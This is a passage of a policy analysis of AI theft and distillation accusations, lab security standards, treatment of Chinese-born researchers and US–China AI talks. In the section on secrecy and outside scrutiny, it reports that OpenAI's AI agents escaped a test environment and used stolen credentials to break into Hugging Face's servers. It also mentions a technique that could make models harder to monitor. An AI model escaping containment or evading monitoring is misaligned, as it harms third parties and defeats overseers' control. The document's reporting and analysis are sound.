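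DeepSeek's release of R1 probably did more than any theft claim to make the public take Chinese AI seriously. Amodei links the release to an "explosion of public attention" and a fall of about 17% in Nvidia's share price. He considers V3, released a month earlier, the more important technical advance, and suspects that R1 attracted more attention partly because users could watch it reason. OpenAI made its accusation after R1 had caused alarm, so it was at least partly responding to that alarm.

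R1 could not have caused everything people credited to it, either. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day DeepSeek released the model. When Sacks said R1 proved the decision right, he was using a new example to defend a decision Trump had already made.

The same order of events recurred in July 2026, when Bessent and Kratsios made their accusations on consecutive days soon after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Fedasiuk writes that the model "compressed a year's worth of unresolved AI policy debate into a single news cycle". If the theft had been the main concern, officials could have spoken when they learned of it. They may have learned of it only after the announcement, but Johnson reported that Kratsios did not say how the government knew.

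Huizenga's bill is the best evidence that the accusations had an effect of their own. He introduced it about seven weeks after Anthropic's report, and parts of it closely resemble the report. The bill lets officials use several signs to infer that someone is extracting a model: the volume and structure of the queries, their concentration on particular abilities, the use of coordinated accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic had described the same signs in February, along with the problem of fraudulent account resellers, which the bill also addresses. It is hard to imagine Congress writing this bill without the accusations, though the resemblance doesn't show whether the drafters used Anthropic's report or spoke to several companies.

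Bloomberg News described the bill as part of a wider effort in Congress to counter China in the AI race. The accusations seem to have given this existing effort a new target. Other major measures had different justifications. According to Johnson, the Commerce Department justified its November chip rule by the risk that buyers would divert chips, without relying on distillation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a June directive that restricted foreign access to a frontier model, ostensibly because of the danger of cyberattacks.

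Ding's case helps test whether officials soften their rhetoric when a claim fails in court. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* reports that after his conviction, Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, promised to protect American technology from "foreign interests that seek to gain an unfair competitive advantage". When the judge threw out the espionage counts, The Next Web observed that these were "precisely the part that made it geopolitical". If the proven facts had been driving the rhetoric, officials might have become more careful about linking AI theft to the Chinese state. Instead, the September advisory and the October sanctions followed. The test isn't clean, because new distillation claims appeared over the same months and the theft convictions still supported the sanctions.

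A timeline is not enough to show that theft claims increase race rhetoric. Researchers could count race language in speeches, hearings and company filings each week, and record whether the speaker or company mentions theft. They could then compare the change after Chinese AI releases that came with an accusation to the change after releases that didn't. If race language rose by 30% after releases with an accusation and 25% after the others, and the releases were otherwise similar, the accusations would have added about five percentage points. DeepSeek's V3 is a useful comparison because it came out before OpenAI made its accusation public.

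The OpenAI breach could serve as a check on this method. It stayed secret for more than a year, so it could not have caused a jump in public race language right after it happened. A jump after the Times reported the breach in July 2024 would be stronger evidence of an effect.

Records of individual decisions would be more convincing than word counts. A legislator's switch from opposing export controls to supporting them after a briefing on distillation would be good evidence, especially if notes from the time recorded the briefing as the reason. Drafts of the bills and the companies' messages to congressional staff could show which provisions came from the accusations. The House committee's 43–0 vote can't show whether the accusations changed anyone's position, because members who already wanted to be tough on China would have voted for the bill anyway.

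## The argument for securing the labs, premise by premise

Any company that loses secrets has a reason to improve its security, whoever took them. The best-known proposals for securing AI labs go much further and would require protection against the intelligence services of major powers. That level of protection would change how the labs work every day. Some supporters argue that the disruption is justified because better security would give developers time to make AI safe.

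### The published calls

Aschenbrenner made the most influential case in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), where he predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He cited Ding's arrest, which he called "probably just the tip of the iceberg", but most of his evidence came from outside AI, such as spies' theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. He wanted data centers guarded like military bases, researchers working in secure rooms, and staff vetted by the government. He also cited an unnamed security expert who thought only something like a government project could bring China's chance of stealing AGI weights below 10%.

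The Washington Times (2024) reported that investigators from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies, and had heard about staff working on laptops at the nearest Starbucks. One insider described a security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. The investigators were right to find this odd, since a thief doesn't have to publish what he has stolen. Edouard Harris, Gladstone's technology chief, also claimed that American AI work "is just being stolen on a routine basis". But the newspaper reported no example, and careless habits show only that theft would be easy.

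RAND's 2024 study of model weights is more useful to a security team. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. It found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods, though mostly against targets outside AI. The study also defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each including everything in the level below.

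| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Size of the attack | Some measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-step login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One specialist, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million | Restricted ways of using the weights, a program to detect disloyal staff |
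| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic secrets, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, uses a matching scale. Its main safeguard is dividing research into compartments, which limit each employee to the work they need to know about. At the top level, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff might have to live on site.

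The Trump administration took up the same concern in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. It told defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies to help American developers protect their work from hackers and insiders, and called for new security standards for data centers that handle sensitive government work.

The September 2026 advisory on distillation deals with a different kind of loss. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended three defenses:

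- Companies should look for suspicious use, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum, or one subscription that does the work of a whole team.
- They should subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers.
- They should compare records with other AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers.

These defenses would not stop a spy from copying a weight file, and an isolated data center would not stop a customer from saving a model's answers.

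### What companies and the government have done

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security by restricting which employees could discuss new projects, moving some technology to computers without an internet connection, and installing fingerprint scanners. The company had sped up these changes after DeepSeek released R1 and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation. The measures may have been sensible, but they were poorly suited to preventing distillation, which uses a model's outputs and doesn't require access to the office.

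In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a stricter standard for its new model, Claude Opus 4, that limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic said it had also responded to distillation by building tools to detect coordinated accounts and tightening identity checks for schools, startups and security researchers, whose programs distillers most often used to open false accounts.

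The labs also share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Members have had an agreement to do this since 2025, and in 2026 they began using it against distillation. In *Security*, a talk for the AI safety organization FAR.AI, one of the leaders of the SL5 Task Force described it as a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want to give American labs the option of SL5, RAND's highest security level, within three years. This goal implies that the labs did not have that option when the group began.

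The government has mostly offered advice. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, could eventually cover security, but the deadlines announced so far concern oversight. Reuters reported in December that six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

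### The argument

The full argument for spending heavily on lab security has five premises:

1. The labs hold secrets whose loss would shorten the American lead.
2. Their present protection would not stop a determined state.
3. Better security would close the routes that thieves actually use.
4. The labs would spend the time saved on making AI safer.
5. Tighter security would not itself make the race more intense.

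Someone who just wants to protect a company's investment needs only the first three premises, but people who want a longer lead for the sake of safety, as Aschenbrenner and Representative Whitesides do, need all five.

### Secrets and the lead

The lead lost to a theft depends on how soon the rival would have found the same method on its own. If a Chinese lab would have needed eight months to discover a training method and needs two months to use a stolen description of it, the theft saves the lab six months. If the lab would have discovered the method in three months, the theft saves it one month.

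Aschenbrenner expected the savings to be very large. He thought American labs would be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and that getting those secrets was probably China's most likely way to stay competitive.

His window of 12 to 24 months ended in June 2026. China has stayed competitive, but the public evidence points to causes other than stolen training methods. He expected better use of reinforcement learning to be one of the breakthroughs. DeepSeek achieved this with R1 soon after OpenAI did with o1, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using o1's answers, not of stealing its training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek's models as an example of new methods making up for a shortage of computing power.

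Defenders of the premise can answer that nobody would know about a successful theft of a training method, and that stealing a single important method could be enough. Their argument is stronger for the weights of future models. Aschenbrenner's worst case was the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because the thief could immediately use thousands of copies to develop a better one. A rival would probably need years to train such a model from scratch, so its weights would be worth far more than anything in the known incidents.

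Ding's case is the other extreme. His company built nothing with the secrets he stole, which shows that a theft can be serious for its victim without changing the US lead.

### Protection against a determined state

There is good evidence that the labs could not keep out a state that made them a top priority. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. Google DeepMind, which Aschenbrenner thought might have the best security of any lab, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4 that year. OpenAI believed that the hacker who read its forum was a private individual, and Google took about 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads. An intelligence service could do at least as well as that hacker or Ding.

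However, RAND's experts rated each method of attack against an average technology company with basic protection, not a frontier lab, and the labs have improved their security since. The experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

The pessimists' view supports the premise about weak protection but undermines the argument as a whole. If nothing can stop such an operation, a lab gains very little by spending billions on security. The best reply is that a state can't give every target top priority. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 ordinary operations a year but only a handful of the largest. China would have to use one of those few against a lab at SL4. Aschenbrenner similarly writes that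 the labs only have to stay ahead of China's actual effort, which he thought was still far below its maximum.

Some people believe it is already too late to secure the labs. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumes that China gets "nightly downloads" of all American AI research. No public evidence supports this. If it were true, the labs would still have reason to protect their next models, but they would first have to find the spies already inside.

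### The routes thieves have used

Most of the known losses would have called for fairly ordinary precautions.

| Incident | How the material or access got out | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | An outsider read employees' discussions | Sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it |
| Ding, 2022–2023 | An employee pasted files into a notes app and uploaded them | Controls on copying, and software that notices confidential text leaving |
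| LLaMA and Miqu, 2023–2024 | Weights leaked after the developers had given copies to outsiders | Handing out fewer copies |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Outsiders used a contractor's credentials and worked out where to find the model | Holding suppliers to the lab's own security standard |
| Claude and other models, since 2024 | Customers allegedly collected answers through false accounts | Identity checks and detection of coordinated use |

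Where RAND's two scales include these measures, they appear at level 2 or 3. The public incidents are therefore a good argument for moderately strong security but a weak one for the most extreme kind. The case for SL5 depends on attacks that nobody has publicly documented. It could still be right, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public. But supporters of SL5 are asking the labs to prepare for predicted attacks, and they shouldn't present Ding's use of a notes app as proof that the prediction is right.

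A thief also needs only one way in. RAND warns that strong protection against hackers does not make up for weak protection against bribery or break-ins, so a lab that fixes the weakness exposed by the last incident may push a capable attacker toward another method.

Distillation is the hardest route to close because it uses the same access that honest customers need. RAND counts it among the 38 methods, and SL3 includes a limit on how many answers one set of login details can get. But by Anthropic's figures, the three Chinese labs it accused averaged only about 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could send that many prompts, so a limit low enough to stop the distillers would also stop many paying customers.

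The agencies' advice to alter answers has problems too. The agencies report that the Chinese companies already check the answers they collect for signs of such defenses. A provider that wrongly suspects an honest customer would also be selling that customer worse answers without saying so. Comparing records between providers looks more promising, because a distiller can spread its accounts so widely that no single provider sees the whole campaign. If better defenses did help delay Z.AI's flagship model in November, they can already delay a rival, though probably by weeks rather than months.

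### What the saved time would buy

Suppose that the best American lab would be 12 months ahead of its best Chinese rival if nobody copied anything. Theft shortens that lead by six months and distillation by three, so the actual lead is three months. These figures are invented, but they illustrate what each kind of security could achieve.

| Security | Lead | Months restored |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 3 months | 0 |
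| Stops distillation only | 6 months | 3 |
| Stops theft only | 9 months | 6 |
| Stops both | 12 months | 9 |

The table assumes that the two losses are independent, but a rival that can no longer steal training methods might collect more answers instead. If its gain from distillation rose from three months to five, stopping theft would restore four months rather than six.

Security also slows the lab down. Aschenbrenner accepts this and argues that the country is better off with 90% of its speed than with secrets that leak at once. He adds that no lab wants to be the only one to slow down, which is a reason to hold all of them to the same standard. A lab that runs 10% slower for a year loses about 1.2 months of progress. Measures that stop all the theft would still leave the lab 4.8 months better off, but measures that stop only a tenth of it would save 0.6 months and leave the lab worse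 off. With these numbers, security has to stop at least a fifth of the theft to make up for the slowdown. The slowdown matters more because Chinese labs are plainly making progress of their own.

The time the lab gains makes AI safer only if the lab spends it on safety. A lab spends a month of its lead on safety when it holds back its next model for a month to test and fix it. Safety work gains three months if the lab spends half of the six restored months this way, six weeks if it spends a quarter, and nothing if it trains the next model as fast as it can.

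Aschenbrenner expects a longer lead to change how developers behave. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. This is plausible for a single national project but less convincing for several competing companies, because the leader may care more about its nearest American rival than about China. If that rival is two months behind, the leader can wait only two months before it loses first place, whether its lead over China is three months or nine. Stopping the theft would give it no more time for safety work unless the American labs agreed to wait together or the government made them.

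Labs do sometimes wait, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, and OpenAI released a successor in November. These delays are better evidence than a promise would be that a company will give up time for safety. But both followed from what the companies had learned about the models, and nothing suggests that either company felt able to wait because its secrets were well protected.

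### Security and the race

*Situational Awareness* also drew the objection that treating AI as a national defense issue makes a race more likely. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his story helps create the dangerous world it describes. The essay builds on the work of Nathan Sears, a scholar who studied why governments had failed to remove the twentieth century's threats to human survival. Sears attributed the failure to leaders treating those threats as national security problems, to be met with military force and deterrence, rather than as dangers to humanity as a whole.

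This objection applies much more to some security measures than others. Requiring two people to approve any copy of a lab's weights threatens nobody, and the lab would want the same rule to guard against criminals. But a lab whose staff have government clearances, live on site and can't travel freely looks like a weapons program. Chinese officials who saw several American companies adopt these measures could reasonably conclude that the United States was building something to use against them, and they might start a similar program.

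Strict secrecy also makes it harder for each side to judge the other's progress, and a government that can't tell how far behind it is may assume the worst. Secrecy could complicate an agreement too, because inspectors checking how much computing power a country is using would need some access to data centers, and SL5 is meant to keep outsiders away from the most important machines.

Aschenbrenner would answer that poor security creates the most dangerous race. If China can copy every advance, the two countries stay even, and neither dares to stop for safety. He may be right about this while his critics are right about the military project. In that case, moderate security would be the safest choice, because it makes copying harder without looking like preparation for war. The incidents can't settle the question because no lab is known to have reached the level of security at which the critics'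 worry becomes serious.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Outsiders can check an AI company's safety claims only if someone inside is free to show them the evidence. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in early October 2026 led to a dispute about that freedom, although neither side has publicly connected it with spying or China.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programs.

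When the dismissals became public on October 1, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later it called their conduct a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of violations but did not disclose what they were. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

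The researchers gave a much more detailed account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they worked with outsiders beyond what their jobs required:

- Korbak said the company told him, but did not put in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. The three wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation as the work went on, and that he had tried to follow them.
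- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He said he had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang said the company's reason was that she had read an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which the department failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

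They also denied leaking to The Information, which had reported in September on a technique in OpenAI's Astra models that could make the models harder to monitor. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

The researchers' account is more specific, and OpenAI could contradict parts of it by publishing emails or its written rules. But the researchers are defending their reputations, and OpenAI may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a rule about confidential information while doing what a manager asked, especially if the rule is new. If Wang's version is accurate, the mistake began with OpenAI's own controls, because RAND's lowest security level includes limiting people to the access they need.

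The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if behavior that was normal one month can lead to dismissal the next, everyone has to guess what is allowed. An employee who has to guess will probably share less with auditors, even when sharing is allowed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that 20 House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. Rules against spies can have the same effect. A rule against sending internal documents to outsiders covers both an engineer who sends them to a competitor and a safety researcher who sends them to METR, and the company decides which of them to punish.

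The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with outside auditors, but in November the company signed agreements with four groups, including METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

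Altman had pledged in September to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but wrote that the program did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the program as a way to keep its commitments under the White House Accord.

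Some limits on evaluators are reasonable, because every additional person with access is a possible leak, as the Mythos intrusion showed. But a company can be open about limiting what evaluators see. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of Apollo's findings can learn what the team was not allowed to examine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at the second of their five levels and add reviews of staff publications at the fourth. A lab that followed their order would give employees a safe way to report a danger before it restricted what they could publish.

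## Effects on Chinese-born researchers and on relations between Washington and Beijing

Stricter staff vetting would most affect researchers from China, who do a large share of American AI research. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, traced the careers of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the 2022 authors at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, compared with 27% and 31% in 2019. An American lab that stopped hiring people from China would lose access to much of the field's talent, although a first degree is only a rough guide to origin and conference papers leave out the work that companies keep secret.

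### The China Initiative

In November 2018, the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a program to prosecute trade-secret theft, hacking and other crimes that benefited China. One of its goals was to find "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers whom China had recruited to pass on technology. The department justified the focus on China by saying that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state, and that about 60% of its trade-secret cases had some connection to China.

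The department never defined what made a case part of the initiative, so *MIT Technology Review* built its own database. By December 2021 it had found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law prosecutors later used against Ding. Another 23 mostly involved scientists accused of hiding Chinese jobs or funding from their universities or grant agencies.

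The low conviction rate is partly misleading, because many defendants were hackers and officials in China whom the United States could not arrest. The cases against scientists are a better test, and several failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 after a jury failed to reach a verdict. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, after the Energy Department told them it had not required him to disclose the Chinese ties in question. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his Chinese funding, but prosecutors did not accuse him of stealing secrets.

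The initiative also had a clear success. In November 2021, a jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation. Prosecutors could show whom he worked for and what he had asked engineers to bring him.

Matthew Olsen, then the Justice Department's head of national security, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutions, but that grouping them under one country's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department treated people with ties to China differently. In September 2024 the House voted to create a similar program, but the bill did not become law.

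### Fear and departures

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). About 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, 42% were afraid to conduct research there, and 61% had thought about leaving. The survey took place around the time prosecutors dropped the case against Chen, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond. Even if the true figures are much lower, many scientists who faced no accusations were worried.

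Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on published papers to track where scientists moved. In 2010, 48% of the Chinese-descent scientists who left the United States went to China or Hong Kong, and by 2021 the share was 67%. According to a summary from Stanford's center on China's economy, departures rose by 75% after the initiative began. The initiative can't account for all of this, because Chinese universities were offering better jobs at the same time and the pandemic disrupted many careers.

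Most leading Chinese AI researchers in the United States have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, looked up 100 top Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. The China Initiative ran from 2018 to 2022, so it evidently did not drive out most of this group. The result is weaker evidence about younger people who decided not to come, and they may matter more in the long run.

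The evidence from inside AI companies is mostly anecdotal. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other companies had tightened their vetting of staff and recruits because of concerns about Chinese espionage. In October 2025 Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, wrote that about 40% of his reason for leaving Anthropic was the company's statements about China, which he considered hostile. He went to Google DeepMind, so the United States kept a scarce researcher whom Anthropic had lost. Suspicion of bias can also hinder security. If someone in OpenAI's human resources department did call Aschenbrenner's warning racist, other employees would be less likely to report a real threat.

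### The claim of selective prosecution

Judge Chhabria said at a hearing that he suspected prosecutors would not have charged Ding if the case had involved another country, but this was not a ruling. To get charges dismissed for selective prosecution, a defendant has to show that the government singled him out for a reason such as race, and that it did not prosecute similar people of other races. Very few defendants can show this, because the government holds the evidence about whom prosecutors decided not to charge.

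The remark was also about a country, which is relevant under the espionage law because the law requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. If a Google engineer had been starting a company in Canada, prosecutors would have had much less reason to consider espionage charges. They might still have charged the theft, as they did with Levandowski. The evidence therefore supports Chhabria's suspicion more strongly for the espionage counts than for the theft counts.

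After the verdict, Ding's lawyers argued that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Both sides may reject some potential jurors without explanation, but *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) bars prosecutors from doing so because of race. If the defense raises a plausible suspicion of this, the prosecutor must give another reason, and the judge decides whether it is genuine. Judge Chhabria rejected the claim in June 2026, according to Law360. He had been openly skeptical of the government's case, so it is less likely that he was just deferring to prosecutors. His finding that jury selection was lawful does not show why the government brought the case.

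The law professor Andrew Kim studied Economic Espionage Act cases from 1996 to 2020 for the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organization. He found that convicted defendants of Asian descent received prison sentences about twice as long as those of defendants with Western names, and that about a third of the Asian Americans accused of spying were never convicted of it or of any other serious crime. Kim inferred ancestry from names. More serious thefts could explain some of the gap in sentences, but they would not as easily explain the rate of failed accusations.

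### The case for concern about China

Counterintelligence officials reply that they focus on China because China does the most stealing. In January 2022 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology and was starting a new one about every 12 hours. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Shedd had made a similar case at the June hearing. Open investigations do not prove theft, but the officials have access to classified evidence that their critics lack.

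The broadest warning came in November 2026. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal and CNN, reports that US authorities believe Beijing is using government agencies, private companies and ordinary citizens to obtain American AI and chip technology through methods that include seduction, investment and hacking.

The article does not identify an official document behind the warning, and some of its evidence is weak. It says Ding uploaded Google's files after a Chinese firm tried to recruit him, but according to the indictment he began about three weeks before the first emails. It does not mention his acquittal on the espionage charges. It also says China's state-backed hackers outnumber the American cybersecurity workforce by at least 50 to one, but the FBI's original comparison was with its own cyber staff. The American cybersecurity workforce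 is more than a million people, so the article's version would require over 50 million hackers.

Better evidence of a state campaign appeared a week later, when Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) described a working group at the Ministry of State Security, under the minister, Chen Yixin, that helps Chinese companies buy and smuggle advanced chips and gathers intelligence on the chip industry. If this is accurate, the Chinese state is directly involved in evading American export controls. But smuggling chips is different from stealing a lab's secrets, and the report does not connect the ministry to any of the known losses at AI companies.

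Officials also have a serious argument for paying attention to employees' ties to China. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and the government can pressure employees' relatives who still live in China. The Korea Daily reports that two men arrested in the United States for spying on the Navy said they were not free to refuse the ministry. An employee in that position may need protection as much as scrutiny. Employees who expect their employer to treat them as suspects will be slower to report being approached.

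### What screening would have caught

Most of the known AI incidents came through outsiders, customers or contractors, so screening staff by national origin would not have prevented them. Levandowski and Williams did steal from their employers, but neither was Chinese.

Ding is the exception, since a rule against hiring Chinese citizens would have kept him out of Google. An ordinary background check probably would not have excluded him, because he began copying files about three years after he joined.

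Google later had several chances to catch Ding. A Google security manager testified that Ding's copying and pasting had stripped out the information that identified the text as Google's, according to Law360, but software that recognized the text itself might still have flagged it. Comparing badge scans with his laptop's location could have shown that he seemed to be in California and China on the same day. A regular check for outside business interests might have found his startup. An FBI agent testified that Ding had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice president he had listed as a reference. A phone call to the real vice president would have exposed the impersonation.

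Watching behavior can also require far fewer investigations per thief than screening by origin. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 1,900 of whom took their first degree in China, and ten employees are stealing secrets, eight of them from the China-trained group. Treating that whole group as suspects would mean investigating about 238 people for each thief found, and it would miss the other two thieves. If an alarm for unusual copying instead flagged 100 people, six of them thieves, the company would investigate about 17 people for each thief found. These numbers are invented, and the assumption that most of the thieves belong to the suspected group favors screening by origin.

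### Beijing's defense of distillation

At the July 2026 talks in Chengdu, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard way of developing AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. It also said it was open to acting against real theft. This committed China to little, because American courts have not decided whether distillation qualifies as theft, and Chinese officials could wait for Washington to show which conduct did.

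China's public statements were harsher. On July 27, days after Bessent threatened sanctions, the commerce ministry accused the United States of "artificial intelligence hegemonism" and said that many American companies, which it did not name, had distilled Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, confirms that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. This differs from what Anthropic complained about, because a company does not need false accounts to use a model that its owner has published for download.

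The day after the American agencies' September advisory, the ministry threatened unspecified "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as an excuse to suppress Chinese AI companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in the same statement the ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI and pointed out that the two presidents had already agreed to hold them. Because the threat depended on American penalties, Beijing could object to the accusation without giving up the talks.

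### China's limits on its own AI companies

China also has security concerns about its AI companies. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. The authorities feared that travelers might reveal confidential information or be detained, as a Huawei executive was in Canada in 2018 at Washington's request. The Information reported around the same time that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports.

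In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. The following month China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. Chinese regulators have also discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips. In November 2026 Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington allows it to buy, and he attributed this to China's effort to develop its own chips.

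Fear of leaks therefore restricts researchers on both sides. A Chinese engineer may face suspicion at an American lab or a travel ban at a Chinese one, and fewer people can move between the two research communities and explain one to the other. The travel advice came soon after R1's release and OpenAI's first accusation against DeepSeek, but the reported reasons were concerns about leaks and detention, so the timing is weak evidence that the accusation led to the advice.

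### Whether accusations have blocked agreement

If accusations of theft made agreement on AI risks impossible, talks should have stopped in 2026, when the accusations were most frequent. They continued.

| 2026 | Accusation or penalty | Talks and agreements |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | White House memo on distillation | Beijing summit agrees to hold AI safety talks |
| July | Accusation against Moonshot, threat of sanctions | Chengdu talks on distillation |
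| September | Joint advisory on six Chinese companies | First AI dialogue, agreement on a channel for AI incidents |
| October–November | Sanctions over Ding's theft, new chip rule | Agreement on human involvement in military decisions |

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue within about two weeks of China's threat of countermeasures, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit later that week, the governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents and planned another round of the dialogue for November, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that the governments would speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could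 keep disputes from escalating.

The Shenzhen summit in November was a harder test because it followed the Nvidia scandal and came three days after the new chip rule. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, quotes a prediction that the scandal would "be in the room". Bessent said afterward that Trump and Xi had not discussed the spying allegations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent did not explain how either country would check that the other complied.

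These agreements are modest, and the two governments might have achieved more without the accusations. An incident channel requires a phone call when something goes wrong, whereas a limit on training dangerous models would require each country to inspect the other's data centers. Accusations of theft make inspections harder to accept, because Americans would worry about what Chinese inspectors might copy and the Chinese about American spies. Some American supporters of talks reinforce the Chinese worry. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials favor the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

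Other disputes probably matter more to US–China relations than the accusations of AI theft and distillation. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington as the main threats to better relations. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) also describes chips and export controls as major unresolved disputes. The Trump administration has also limited its response to the accusations, holding back from blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing.
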